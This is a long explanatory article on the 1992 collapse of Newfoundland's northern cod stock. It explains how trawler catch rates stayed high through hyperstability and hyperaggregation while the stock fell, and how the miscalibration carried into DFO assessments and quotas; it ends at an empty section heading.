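# The Grand Banks cod collapse and measurements that hide an approaching threshold

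## The northern cod fishery and how its fish were counted

Northern cod is the stock of Atlantic cod (*Gadus morhua*) that lives off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, Canada. A stock is a population that managers treat as one unit. People fished this one for about five hundred years before it collapsed around 1990, and the Canadian government closed the fishery in July 1992. Scientists still argue over the case, largely because trawler catch rates, one of the main measures the government used to assess the stock, had risen for much of the previous decade.

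Popular accounts often refer loosely to northern cod as "Grand Banks cod". In 1989, when doubts about the official estimates became public, the federal fisheries minister appointed a panel led by Leslie Harris, a university president. Its report, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris 1990), placed the stock in three statistical divisions of the Northwest Atlantic: 2J off southern Labrador, 3K off northeastern Newfoundland, and 3L, which includes the northern part of the Grand Bank. Managers write the three together as 2J3KL. Cod on the southern Grand Bank and off Newfoundland's south coast belong to other stocks with their own histories. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (DFO), the federal department in charge, still rates the south-coast stock as critical.

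The boundaries are partly a convenience. Fish cross them, and the panel found no solid evidence that the line north of 2J separates two populations. It described northern cod as a complex of groups that gather to spawn on the outer continental shelf, at Hamilton Bank, Belle Isle Bank, Funk Island Bank and the northern Grand Bank, but could not say whether these groups were genetically distinct.

### The fishery up to July 1992

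English ships may have fished these waters as early as 1481. By the panel's reconstruction, the yearly catch averaged about 250,000 tonnes in the century before 1950 and never reached 350,000 before 1959. The early figures are rough because the panel estimated the weight of fresh cod by multiplying exports of dried fish by 3 or 3.93.

Large trawlers expanded the fishery in the late 1950s and 1960s. They could drag nets along the seabed in the deep water of the outer shelf, where the cod gathered to spawn and where older gear had never reached them. Reported catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Baird, Bishop and Murphy write in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that foreign fleets took about 690,000 tonnes that year and Canada about 120,000. Portugal and Spain each caught more than Canada did.

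The fishing nations managed these waters jointly through a commission that had regulated little besides the mesh size of nets. In the early 1970s it introduced a total allowable catch (TAC), a yearly quota for the stock. It set the first quotas so high that the fleets could not fill them, and from 1973 to 1976 catches were well below the TAC while the stock kept shrinking. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

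In 1977 Canada extended its fishing jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles from the coast, which brought most of the stock under its control. Part of the Grand Bank lies beyond that line, and in 1986 foreign fleets still reported catching 66,583 tonnes of cod from 2J3KL, about seven times their allocation. But Canada cut the foreign share sharply and set out to let the spawning stock rebuild. It also subsidised a national trawler fleet (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021, *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*). The TAC rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984. From 1982 to the end of the decade, catches ran between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the fishery had yielded before the trawlers came. In 1988 and 1989 DFO's scientists concluded that they had been overestimating the stock for years.

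On 2 July 1992 John Crosbie, the federal fisheries minister, announced a two-year moratorium. In that day's press release, *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992), Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated that all cod aged three and over weighed 530,000 to 700,000 tonnes in total. Fish aged seven and over, which were old enough to spawn, made up only 50,000 to 110,000 tonnes of that, about a tenth of their long-term average.

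The closure hit a coast with few other sources of income. Harris's panel had counted 34,900 jobs, on boats and in fish plants, in the communities bordering the three divisions. Counts of the people put out of work depend on who is included. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium*, the moratorium put about 30,000 people in the province out of work, some 12 percent of its labour force. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Major Milestones* reports that about 28,000 fishers and plant workers were eligible for income support, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* gives a broader total of some 40,000 fishers and related workers. The closure was meant to last two years but lasted thirty-two. DFO reopened the fishery in 2024, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*.

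### Trawlers in winter, traps in summer

Two different fisheries caught cod from this stock. Offshore, mainly in winter, trawlers towed their nets through dense groups of cod that were spawning or about to spawn. Inshore, mainly in summer, fishers in small boats used fixed gear to catch cod that had followed their food towards the coast. This gear included cod traps (large box-shaped nets moored near the shore), gillnets, longlines and handlines. In 1988 traps took about 50,000 tonnes, gillnets 34,000, handlines 14,000 and longlines 3,000. The inshore fishery took between 10 and 30 percent of the total catch in the 1960s and between 30 and 60 percent after 1977.

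Traps and trawls sample the stock differently. A family might set its trap in the same berth every summer, so its catch depended on how many cod came to that spot. That number varied with water temperature and the supply of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, so trap catches swung widely from year to year for reasons that had little to do with the size of the stock. Trawler captains searched for cod with sonar and other electronic aids and towed where they found the densest concentrations. Their catches were steadier and came from the places where cod were still plentiful. DFO built its commercial index of abundance from the offshore fleet alone.

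### Biomass, catch rate and catchability

Nobody could count all the cod in such a large area of ocean. Managers wanted to know the biomass, the total weight of fish in the stock or in a stated part of it. Harris's panel was careful to distinguish biomass from the number of fish, because a thousand fish of two kilograms have the same biomass as a hundred fish of twenty kilograms. A stock can therefore keep its weight for some years while its numbers fall, if few young fish are joining and the older ones are still growing. The panel thought this had been happening since 1984.

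Since they could not weigh the stock, scientists used proxies. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters, on the understanding that the two move together. The cheapest proxy for abundance is the catch rate, also called catch per unit effort (CPUE): the fish caught divided by the fishing effort spent, for instance tonnes per hour of trawling. Fishing companies produce such figures in the ordinary course of business, for thousands of tows a year. The link to the stock is a short equation:

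catch rate = catchability × abundance

Catchability, usually written *q*, is the ratio of catch rate to abundance. Suppose trawlers average two tonnes an hour on a stock of a million tonnes. If the stock falls to half a million and *q* stays the same, they will average one tonne an hour, and the logbooks will show the decline. If *q* doubles as the stock halves, they will still average two tonnes an hour. Someone with only the logbooks cannot tell a healthy stock from a shrinking one that boats have become better at catching.

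*q* might rise because engines, nets and fish-finding instruments improve and skippers learn the grounds. The fish may also pack more tightly as their numbers drop, so a trawler that finds a school catches as much as before. Fisheries scientists call the result hyperstability, a catch rate that falls more slowly than the stock.

The research survey was meant to avoid these problems. A government vessel makes standard tows with the same kind of net at stations that scientists pick at random within bands of depth, so the results do not depend on skippers' skill at finding fish. Scientists divide the survey area by the area the net swept and multiply by the average catch per tow to get a minimum figure for the stock. Surveys have a catchability too, however, because the net misses some of the fish in its path, and cold water or a change in the date of the cruise can move cod out of its reach.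 Scientists therefore read the result as an index of the trend and hope that the proportion missed stays about constant. A survey also makes fewer tows than a fleet does in a season, so its results vary more.

Fishing mortality, written *F*, is the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock. If fishing were the only cause of death, a fraction e^(−F) of the fish would survive each year. That is 82 percent at an *F* of 0.2, and 37 percent at an *F* of 1.0, close to the rate Baird and colleagues report for the mid-1970s. Canada's usual target was a rate known as F0.1, about 0.2 for this stock, which DFO equated with catching some 20 percent of the fishable cod each year. It is called F0.1 because, at that rate, a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much yield as it did when fishing was just beginning. Between 1977 and 1983 managers aimed lower, at 0.16, to speed the stock's rebuilding.

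Scientists set the quota by applying the target rate to their estimate of the stock. If the estimate was double the true size, the quota was also about twice as large as it should have been, and a fleet that stayed within it would still overfish.

### How an assessment rebuilds the past

That estimate came from the stock assessment, which scientists carry out periodically to estimate stock size and fishing mortality. Its core is a calculation called cohort analysis or virtual population analysis. Technicians sample the landed fish and determine their ages, which lets scientists divide each year's catch by age. All the cod born in one year form a year-class. Harris's panel illustrated the method with the class of 1982. Scientists add up the fish of that class caught in 1985 as three-year-olds, in 1986 as four-year-olds, and so on until none are left, then add the number that died of natural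 causes. The total is the number that were there at the start.

In practice scientists work backwards one year at a time. The number alive at one age is the number alive a year later, scaled up for natural deaths, plus the catch in between, also scaled up a little:

N(a) = N(a+1) × e^M + C(a) × e^(M/2)

Here *N* is the number of fish alive at the start of age *a*, *C* is the catch at that age, and *M* is the rate of natural death. Nobody measures *M* directly each year; 0.2 is a conventional value for cod. The table applies the formula to an invented year-class, with *M* = 0.2, under two guesses about how many fish live to age ten.

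| Age | Caught at this age (millions) | Alive, if 10 million reach age 10 | Alive, if 20 million reach age 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | not yet fished | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 23 | 35 |
| 8 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| 7 | 20 | 77 | 95 |
| 6 | 25 | 122 | 144 |

The guesses differ by a factor of two at age ten, but the estimates for age six differ by only 18 percent. This is because most of the fish alive at six were later caught, and both columns use the same catches. The method is therefore good for estimating past numbers but poor for estimating current ones. For a year-class that is still in the water, scientists have only a few catches to add up, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the guess about the survivors.

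The panel put the same problem more bluntly. If a harvest of 150,000 tonnes was a quarter of the stock, the stock was 600,000 tonnes; if it was 15 percent, the stock was a million. The catch alone does not show which is right, yet managers need to know the stock size to set next year's quota.

Estimates for the latest years therefore need evidence from outside the catch record, which comes from two proxies, the catch rate and the survey. Scientists estimate catchability by comparing either proxy with the reconstructed stock size in years for which the reconstruction is reliable. They then use that value to convert the latest proxy reading into a stock size, which replaces the guess. This procedure, called tuning or calibration, is sound as long as catchability stays constant. If catchability has gradually risen, the conversion overestimates the stock, and the error carries over into the quota.

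For northern cod the outside evidence was thin at first. Baird and colleagues, who worked on these assessments at DFO, call the calibrations of the early 1970s "at best tenuous". Scientists then had short survey series from West German, Soviet and Canadian ships, and in some cases assumed that fishing effort had stayed about constant. From 1977 to 1979 they inferred fishing mortality from the fleets' fishing effort. In 1980 they began to use commercial catch rates, standardised with a statistical model to make different vessels and seasons comparable. Until 1987 they tuned the assessment with various mixtures of these rates and the survey results. Both series effectively began in 1978, because the trawler fleet had changed too much around that time for the older catch rates to be useful. Ten years is a short series for tuning an assessment, particularly when the stock was growing for most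 of that time and there was little evidence of how either index would behave in a decline.

The catch record was also incomplete, and tuning could not correct for this. Crews threw small fish overboard, some vessels under-reported their catches, and lost gillnets kept killing fish. Harris's panel guessed that these unrecorded deaths might total 30,000 tonnes a year.

### Thresholds and reference points

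A fish stock may decline steadily and recover at a similar pace once fishing stops. It may also fall past a threshold, below which the population behaves differently. In cod, biologists suspect a threshold of this kind, called an Allee effect or depensation. When numbers become very low, population growth per head falls, perhaps because mates are scarce or because predators take a larger share of the few young.

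Schijns and colleagues included such an effect, called depensation, in their model of the stock. In the usual form of the model, the yearly growth of the biomass is r × (1 − B/k) × B, where *r* is the highest growth rate, *B* the biomass and *k* the largest biomass the sea can support. Below a quarter of *k*, they multiply this growth by 4B/k, which shrinks with the stock. If a stock falls from a quarter of *k* to an eighth, the surplus available for catching or regrowth drops by about 42 percent in the ordinary model and by about 71 percent with depensation. A catch that the larger stock could replace may then push the smaller one down further. The threshold of a quarter of *k* is a modelling choice, and the true threshold for northern cod, if there is one, is uncertain. Schijns and colleagues point out that DFO's own assessment model did not include depensation.

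A reference point, unlike a threshold, is a stock level that managers choose in order to divide zones and trigger rules. DFO uses a Limit Reference Point to separate its "critical" zone from its "cautious" zone, and an Upper Stock Reference to mark where the "healthy" zone begins. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates the spawning biomass of northern cod at 2.3 times the limit, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.7, and gives a 70 percent probability that the stock is above the Upper Stock Reference. Biology informs where managers set these points, but a committee can move one without any change in the stock. A stock can also cross a real threshold that is far from any reference point. Managers know only the estimated biomass, so if catchability changes unnoticed, the stock can fall below a reference point or a threshold without the estimates showing it.

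## Trawler catch rates in the Bonavista corridor, 1983 to 1992

The Bonavista corridor is a stretch of the continental shelf off northeastern Newfoundland, between 48 and 50 degrees north. Northern cod cross it in spring on their way from the shelf edge to the coast. It lies across the line between divisions 3K and 3L, and by 1991 nearly all the dense winter schools that trawlers found were at its latitude. From 1983 a research vessel surveyed the corridor with echosounders in late spring and early summer. Comparing the fleet's records with the survey's shows how trawlers could keep up their catch rates while the stock collapsed.

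### The power model

To allow for a catchability that changes with the size of the stock, fisheries scientists raise the biomass to a power:

CPUE = a × biomass^b

Here *a* is a scaling constant and *b* sets the shape of the relationship. When *b* is 1, catchability is constant and equal to *a*. When *b* is between 0 and 1, the catch rate is hyperstable.

If *b* = 0.5, the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the biomass. When the stock falls by 75 percent, a quarter of it is left, and the catch rate falls by only 50 percent because the square root of a quarter is a half. An analyst who assumed proportionality would conclude that half the stock remained, twice the true amount. Catchability, which is the catch rate divided by biomass, equals a × biomass^(b−1) and doubles in this example.

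The table gives the catch rate, as a percentage of its starting value, for four values of *b*.

| Stock left | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 | b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 87 | 94 | 106 |
| 50% | 50 | 71 | 87 | 115 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 | 76 | 132 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 63 | 158 |

Early losses are the hardest to see. With *b* at 0.5, a stock that has lost a quarter of its weight yields a catch rate only 13 percent lower, which is easy to attribute to weather or a poor season. In the last column, where *b* is negative, the catch rate keeps rising as the stock shrinks. Estimating *b* requires a separate measure of the stock as well as catch rates, taken over a wide enough range of stock sizes to show the curve.

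### How trawlers keep catching from a shrinking stock

A stock's biomass is its average density multiplied by the area it occupies. A trawl samples only the density in its own path, so a tow through a school that is as dense as ever catches as much as ever, even if half the other schools have gone. Using data from the government's research surveys, Atkinson, Bishop and colleagues found in *Distribution changes and abundance of northern cod (Gadus morhua), 1981–1993* (1997) that the stock's range shrank as its abundance declined. If a stock declines mainly by losing area, catch per hour in the remaining area will show little of the decline.

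Captains follow the densest fish, so the area they trawl shrinks along with the cod's range. Their average catch rate therefore leaves out the abandoned grounds, where tows would come up empty.

The usual measure of effort also omits the time spent searching for fish. Suppose a trawler searches for one hour, then tows for two and catches ten tonnes, a catch rate of five tonnes per hour of trawling. If schools become so scarce that it must search for ten hours before making another two-hour tow that catches ten tonnes, its catch rate is still five tonnes per hour of trawling, but its catch per hour of searching and towing combined has dropped from 3.3 tonnes to 0.8.

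For northern cod, search time may have mattered less than the behaviour of the fish. Government observers sailed on some of the trawlers and recorded the position, duration and catch of each tow. Kulka, Wroblewski and Narayanan (1995), in *Recent changes in the winter distribution and movements of northern Atlantic cod*, used these records to follow the schools week by week, and judged that the fleet had easily found cod and stayed with them in every year studied. Between 1986 and 1988 the schools moved distances of about 100 kilometres along the edge of the shelf. In 1990 they moved much less, and by 1991 they hardly moved at all. That winter the trawlers fished one concentration near the boundary of 3K and 3L, which was easy to find again because it stayed in about the same place from January to April.

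The observers' tallies allow a rough check on how this affected catches. Kulka and his co-authors counted the tows that caught cod at five tonnes an hour or more, a rate they took as a sign of a dense school. The shares below are those counts divided by all the observed January tows that caught any cod.

| January of | Observed tows with cod | Tows at 5 tonnes an hour or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
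| 1989 | 1,593 | 662 | 42% |
| 1990 | 1,200 | 694 | 58% |
| 1991 | 1,028 | 619 | 60% |
| 1992 | 998 | 343 | 34% |

In January 1991, eighteen months before the moratorium, a trawler was more likely to make a very good tow than in January 1989. The share of very good tows did not fall sharply until January 1992, and in late February the government closed the domestic offshore fishery. The figures cover a single month of each year and do not adjust for differences between vessels, so they can indicate only the direction of change.

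### Hyperaggregation

In a hyperstable fishery, the density of the schools holds steady while the area they cover shrinks. Sometimes the remaining fish pack together more tightly, so local density rises as the total falls. This is called hyperaggregation, and it can produce the negative exponent in the last column of the first table.

The main study of hyperaggregation in northern cod is *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999), by George Rose of Memorial University of Newfoundland and David Kulka of DFO. They used 275,488 trawl tows recorded by observers, along with acoustic surveys of the Bonavista corridor. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, by Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), uses the same number of tows and describes how both kinds of data were collected.

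The tows date from January to July of 1981 to 1992 and cover all three divisions, with 65,702 of them in the corridor. Observers covered about 20 percent of vessel-days before 1987 and 90 to 100 percent of the winter fishery from then on. The researchers standardised catches for vessel, gear, tow duration and month before comparing them.

An acoustic survey sends pulses of sound down from a ship and records the echoes from fish. To check that the echoes were cod, the research crews made short tows through the groups they detected, and cod made up more than 90 percent of the catch every time. Until 1989 the main purpose of the cruises was to catch and tag cod, and the early equipment was not calibrated well enough to give tonnages. To compare those years with later ones, the researchers counted individual fish echoes within randomly placed sections of the old charts and adjusted for the width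 of the sound beam. Where fish were packed closely, their echoes overlapped and the counts came out too low, which would make an increase in density look smaller than it was. From 1990 the researchers had calibrated instruments and could estimate the biomass in the corridor.

Rose and Kulka estimated that the corridor held more than 450,000 tonnes of cod in June 1990, under 300,000 tonnes in 1991, about 125,000 in 1992 and under 25,000 in 1993. This was a fall of roughly 95 percent in three years. Rose and colleagues report that the density of cod at the start of the decline was about four times the level of the 1980s.

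Rose and Kulka found that the area of high cod density shrank from about 1,250 square kilometres to 500 and then to 100, and that the area the trawlers fished shrank as well. Even 1,250 square kilometres is less than half of one percent of the roughly 355,000 that the research survey covered. A standard tow placed at random would almost always miss such a patch, while the trawlers had little trouble finding it.

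For the stock as a whole, catch rates correlated negatively with biomass (*r* = −0.45), so they tended to be higher in years when there were fewer cod. This moderate correlation is weak evidence by itself. It accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and if it rests on one point for each of the twelve years from 1981 to 1992, it falls short of the usual 5 percent level of significance, which requires a correlation of about 0.58 in either direction. For the argument about the collapse, though, the absence of a strong positive correlation matters more than whether the true figure is below zero, because catch rates that do not rise and fall with abundance fail as an index of it.

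Within the corridor the fit was positive, with an exponent of 0.53, close to the square-root case above. At that exponent, a 72 percent fall, from 450,000 tonnes to 125,000, would lower the catch rate by about 49 percent. Catch rates in the corridor followed the number of cod there, but changed less than proportionally. For some years, however, cod numbers in the corridor grew while the stock as a whole shrank, so a fleet working there had rising catch rates. Rose and colleagues found that every index they had for this southern area, from the fishery, the echosounders and the research trawls, rose as the stock declined. A research survey limited to the corridor would therefore have been as misleading as the fleet's catch rates.

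In 2J, the northernmost division, Rose and Kulka found that the catch rate did track the biomass. Cod there were leaving or dying, no new fish were replacing them, and trawlers caught less. The same gear, and often the same ships, therefore produced a usable index in one part of the stock's range and a misleading one in another, depending on where the remaining fish gathered. An average of the two areas weighted by fishing effort mostly reflected the high catch rates where the fish had gathered.

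### Hutchings's tow counts and nested aggregations

Jeffrey Hutchings reached a similar view of the catch rate using only the research surveys. The survey stations are chosen at random, so the proportion of tows that hit dense concentrations of fish is a fair guide to how much of the sea holds them. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996), he sorted the survey tows from 1981 to 1992 into three classes by weight of cod.

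| Cod per survey tow | Share of tows, 1981 | Share of tows, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

Tows through moderately dense cod almost disappeared, while tows through very dense cod stayed at about 1.5 percent of all tows until 1992 and then dropped to zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the average tow brings up 10 kg in the lowest density class, 250 kg in the middle one and 1,000 kg in the top one. Weighting these by Hutchings's shares gives an overall average of about 78 kg per tow in 1981 and 30 kg in 1992, a fall of 62 percent. A captain who fished only in the densest class would catch 1,000 kg per tow in both years. The dense patches would hold 19 percent of the stock in 1981 and 51 percent in 1992. If the fleet took the same tonnage from those patches in both years, it would remove 2.6 times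 as large a fraction of the stock in 1992 as in 1981, with no change in its ships or its catch rate.

Hutchings explained the pattern with a model of nested aggregations. In this model, the stock has a small, constant number of dense groups, each surrounded by an area of lower density. Fish keep moving from these areas into the dense groups and replace the cod that trawlers remove, so the groups stay dense while their surroundings thin out. When the surroundings can no longer supply enough fish, the dense groups disappear quickly. Hutchings argued that this accounts for the changes in trawl and fixed-gear catch rates, the rise in catchability as biomass fell, and the rapid increase in fishing mortality.

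His evidence is consistent with hyperaggregation but cannot confirm it. The top class has no upper limit, so tows of 600 kg and six tonnes count the same, and the density within the dense patches could have risen fourfold without changing the 1.5 percent. That figure also rests on only about seven tows a year, since the autumn surveys averaged about 487 tows a year between 1983 and 1996. A few more or fewer in a year would change the share noticeably, so it can be called constant only within a wide margin.

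The two accounts also differ on how fish came to be concentrated in the south. Hutchings found no southward shift in distribution, while Rose and Kulka's group did, and this dispute bears on what caused the collapse. Both accounts agree that crews trawling dense schools could not have seen the decline in their catch rates in time.

### How concentrated the stock became

Kulka (1998) returned to the question in *Spatial analysis of northern Atlantic cod distribution with respect to bottom temperature*, using survey data independent of the fleet. The paper mapped cod density from autumn survey catches and measured how much of the stock lay in the most crowded fifth of the survey area. That fifth held about 71 percent of the biomass up to 1988 and an average of 89 percent from 1989 to 1991. The share then fell to 76 percent, by which time few dense concentrations were left.

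If the share of the fish in the densest fifth of the survey area rises from 71 to 89 percent, the whole stock can lose a fifth of its weight without lowering the average density there. This effect is milder than the fourfold rise in the corridor, partly because a fifth of the survey area is about 71,000 square kilometres, while the schools cover a thousand square kilometres or less.

Kulka wrote that the cod "went beyond hyper-stability", because their local density increased just as their biomass began to decline. He also noted that Atkinson and colleagues found that the area holding 90 percent of the stock began to shrink in 1989, two years before their biomass figures began to fall. The distribution of the cod may therefore have changed before the surveys could detect a decline in their numbers.

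His maps show that the southern concentration of the stock, at the latitude of the corridor, was the last to disappear. Before 1987 the northern one, off Labrador, covered about 200,000 square kilometres at densities above 100 kg per tow. By 1991 it had shrunk to 25,000, and the next year it was gone. The middle one grew from about 50,000 square kilometres in the early 1980s to 150,000 in 1989 and had vanished by 1991. The southern one held at around 50,000 until 1991. The fishing fleet's winter records show much the same order. Kulka and colleagues drew three boxes around the places where trawlers usually found schools, which covered 16 percent of the fished area and held 70 percent of the biomass. The northern box held 50 to 85 percent of the fish in the three boxes from 1980 to 1983. The southern box held half of them in 1990 and 95 percent in 1991.

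Judging by the catch rates, the density within schools peaked in 1990, returned to its 1986 to 1988 levels in 1991, and was about the same in January and February 1992. By then the average school was about as dense as it had been when the stock was several times larger. The main change was that there were far fewer schools.

Until 1988 trawlers found hardly any dense schools below 600 metres, but after that they made substantial catches down to 1,100 metres, mostly in the north. So the schools were spreading over a wider range of depths even as they concentrated in a smaller area. Some of the good catches of 1989 and 1990 came from water that the fleet had rarely found worth fishing. Moving to deeper water is another way a fleet can find new fish as its old grounds fail.

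### Nets too full to bring aboard

During the 1980s, the trawler companies' practical problem was catching too much fish at once. *Methods employed by the Canadian offshore fleet* (Kulka 1989) used observers' reports to describe how crews tried to limit their catches. Tows of more than 25 tonnes were not uncommon in some areas, and sometimes a net was too full to bring aboard. Crews had to gut and ice the fish promptly, and they could not keep up with a 30-tonne haul. The ships were also switching to storing fish in containers, which left less space for processing.

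Captains first tried to limit the size of each catch by towing for less time. The average tow shortened from about two hours in 1980 to just under one and a half in 1987, but this did not help enough because the nets tended to fill soon after they reached the bottom. Crews also threw away part of the catch. Discarding and dumping rose from less than 0.5 percent of the catch by weight in 1980 to 11 percent in 1986, until new rules in 1987 counted discarded fish against the quota. From 1983, companies also had openings called windows cut in the end of the net where the catch collects, to let fish escape once the net had filled past a certain point. Crews used windows in 10 percent of observed tows in 1983 and 78 percent in 1988. On average, captains placed them to hold a tow to about 12 tonnes, though preferences ranged from 4 to 20, and they often sewed the windows shut when fishing was poor.

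The observed catch per hour shows how uneven the trend was across the three divisions.

| Year | 2J (tonnes per hour) | 3K (tonnes per hour) | 3L (tonnes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1981 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 1982 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 1983 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1984 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 1985 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 1986 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1987 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

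The 2J figures for 1984 to 1986 are not very reliable because they come from only 8, 17 and 25 observed tows. In 3K, where observers saw hundreds or thousands of tows in most years, the catch rate roughly quadrupled between 1980 and 1987, while in 3L it changed little.

These practices push the catch rate in different directions. A window that releases fish lowers the recorded catch even if the number of cod in the sea has not changed. So does a larger mesh, and the average mesh grew from 128 to about 137 millimetres. Fish dumped overboard never appear in a catch rate based on landings. A shorter tow raises the catch per hour when the net fills early, because it cuts out the hours spent dragging a full net. When a captain adjusts his tow time, fishing ground and window so that each haul comes to about 12 tonnes, the catch per tow partly reflects his choices and is a poor guide to the number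 of cod.

Kulka concluded in 1989 that the new methods had probably lowered catchability and depressed the catch rate relative to the actual abundance of fish, though he could not say by how much. He also took the spread of these methods as evidence that the commercial concentrations were getting denser, since companies would not have gone to such trouble otherwise. Both points still hold, but they call for opposite corrections to the catch rate. An analyst who knew only about the windows would have adjusted it upwards, making the stock look even healthier. One who also knew that the fish were packing together would have adjusted it downwards, probably by more. Gear catchability was already well studied in 1989, but Kulka and his colleagues did not publish the maps of the winter schools until 1995.

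Slower towing introduced a similar bias. Kulka and colleagues noted that the average speed of observed trawlers fell from 7.2 kilometres an hour in 1980 to 5.6 in 1991. With a net about 20 metres wide at the mouth, an hour's tow swept 0.144 square kilometres in 1980 and 0.112 in 1991. A catch of five tonnes an hour thus meant about 35 tonnes of cod per square kilometre in 1980 and 45 in 1991, assuming the net caught everything in its path. Catch rates in tonnes per hour would not have shown this increase in density of nearly 30 percent.

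### Putting the area back in

A catch rate becomes a better index once it takes account of the area the fish occupy. The method in both of Kulka's mapping studies divides the sea into zones of similar density, multiplies the area of each by its catch per hour, divides by the area a trawl sweeps in an hour, and adds up the results:

biomass = sum over zones of (area × catch per hour) ÷ (area swept per hour)

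If the dense zone halves in size while its catch per hour stays the same, its contribution to this total also halves, but an ordinary average over the fleet's tows would not change. For the commercial data, Kulka and colleagues used a fine grid and averaged the catches within a circle 14 kilometres across, the length of a typical tow.

Observers had been recording the position of each tow since 1980, so much of the raw material for such an index existed while catch rates were still rising. Some of it was thin, because four-fifths of vessel-days before 1987 went unobserved. The method also needs tows in poor water, and a commercial fleet has no reason to make many of those. Kulka and his co-authors argued that trawlers had fished around the edges of the concentrations often enough to show where the cod stopped, except perhaps in the far northwest, where heavy ice may have kept ships out.

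The few tows made away from dense schools showed how scarce cod had become on some grounds. In March 1991, trawlers explored the 500-metre depth contour in 2J, where the northern schools had once wintered. Ice did not keep them out, but most of their tows caught less than 20 kg of cod an hour, and six caught between 200 and 750 kg. Farther south that month, ships on the last big concentration were still catching five tonnes an hour or more. Because those ships made most of the tows, the average catch rate mainly reflected their catches.

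## The official stock estimates and the disputed role of catch rates

Trawler catch rates affected the quota through the yearly stock assessment. DFO's scientists did the calculations and submitted them for review to either the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), the international body for the region's fisheries, or the Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee (CAFSAC), where the department's scientists reviewed each other's work. The scientists changed the method almost every year between 1978 and 1992, so catch rates strongly influenced some assessments and had little effect on others.

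### Which index calibrated each assessment

In *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, DFO scientists Murphy and Shelton (1997) went through the assessments one by one. They relied partly on *A narrative of NAFO Divs. 2J3KL cod assessments*, a history that Bishop and Shelton compiled from published and unpublished records. The table follows Murphy and Shelton's account.

| Assessment | Evidence used to calibrate it |
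|---|---|
| 1978, 1979 | Trawlers' fishing effort; in 1978, Soviet and Spanish effort for 1963 to 1973 |
| 1980, 1981 | Standardised catch rates from 1962 onwards |
| 1982 | Catch rates from 1962, in two pieces joined at 1979; scientists also tried the survey of 2J |
| 1983 | Catch rates alone, joined in the same way |
| 1984 | Catch rates and survey separately, results averaged |
| 1985 | Catch rates from 1977 to 1984 only |
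| 1986 | Recent catch rates and survey separately; scientists chose a likely value from the range |
| 1987 | Recent catch rates and survey separately, results averaged |
| 1988 | Both together, with the survey carrying about seven times the weight |
| 1989 | Both separately, results averaged |
| 1990, 1991 | Both together, using catch rates by age since 1983 |
| 1992 | January: as in 1990. May and June: survey alone |

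Catch rates were available from 1962, giving more years for tuning than any survey, but they came from a mostly foreign fleet before 1977 and a mostly Canadian one afterwards. At first the scientists treated the record as one series. In September 1982 they standardised the catch rates for 1962 to 1979 and for 1979 to 1982 separately, then scaled the two pieces to agree in 1979. This works only if 1979 was typical of both periods.

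Suppose the old fleet caught one tonne an hour for every million tonnes of cod in the sea, and the new fleet caught 1.5 tonnes. A scientist who used the old fleet's record to interpret the new fleet's catch rate would report 1.5 million tonnes of cod when there were only a million. Murphy and Shelton found a difference in this direction. After 1977, each extra tonne of cod in the sea added more to the catch rate than before.

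Baird and Bishop (1989), in *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J and 3KL*, tested how much it mattered to join the years before 1978 to the later ones. Calibrating with the whole series from 1962 to 1988 gave a fishing mortality of 0.10 for 1988, while using only the years since 1978 gave about 0.30. For the same catch, the lower rate implies a stock more than two and a half times as large. They rejected the long series because its errors ran in the same direction for years at a time.

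In the 1985 assessment, the scientists stopped using catch rates from before 1977 to calibrate their estimate of the stock, and the estimate fell sharply. Murphy and Shelton, who defend most of the department's use of catch rates, concede that joining those older rates to the later ones was a mistake.

The mistake affected the quota. The 1983 assessment used only the joined catch rates, and that year officials came to believe that the spawning stock had reached its target of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. Baird and colleagues record that the scientists then gave up the lower fishing rate meant to rebuild the stock and advised fishing at F0.1. The stock was well short of the target. *Stock Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod in 2006* (2006), a later official assessment, estimates that all cod aged three and over, including those too young to spawn, totalled just over a million tonnes in the mid-1980s.

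### Halfway between two answers

Once the scientists began to use the survey alongside the catch rates, they had two estimates of the stock to choose between, and according to Baird and colleagues, the survey's was always smaller. To choose a fishing mortality, the scientists looked for a high correlation between the index and the reconstructed stock, errors without a pattern in recent years, and a fitted line that passed close to the origin, so that no fish meant no catch. These three tests tended to favour different values, and the scientists did not always apply the same ones from year to year.

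Baird and colleagues write that they usually settled on a stock size midway between the two estimates, since they saw no justification for giving either index more weight. Murphy and Shelton object to critics who call this the usual practice. They count averages only in 1984, 1987 and 1989, plus 1986, when the scientists picked a likely value from several runs. But those are four of the six years from 1984 to 1989, when both indices were in regular use, so "usually" is fair for that period.

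A midpoint is reasonable if the errors in both indices are random. If one index is biased, about half of its bias goes into the estimate and then into the quota.

### Winters's critique of 1986

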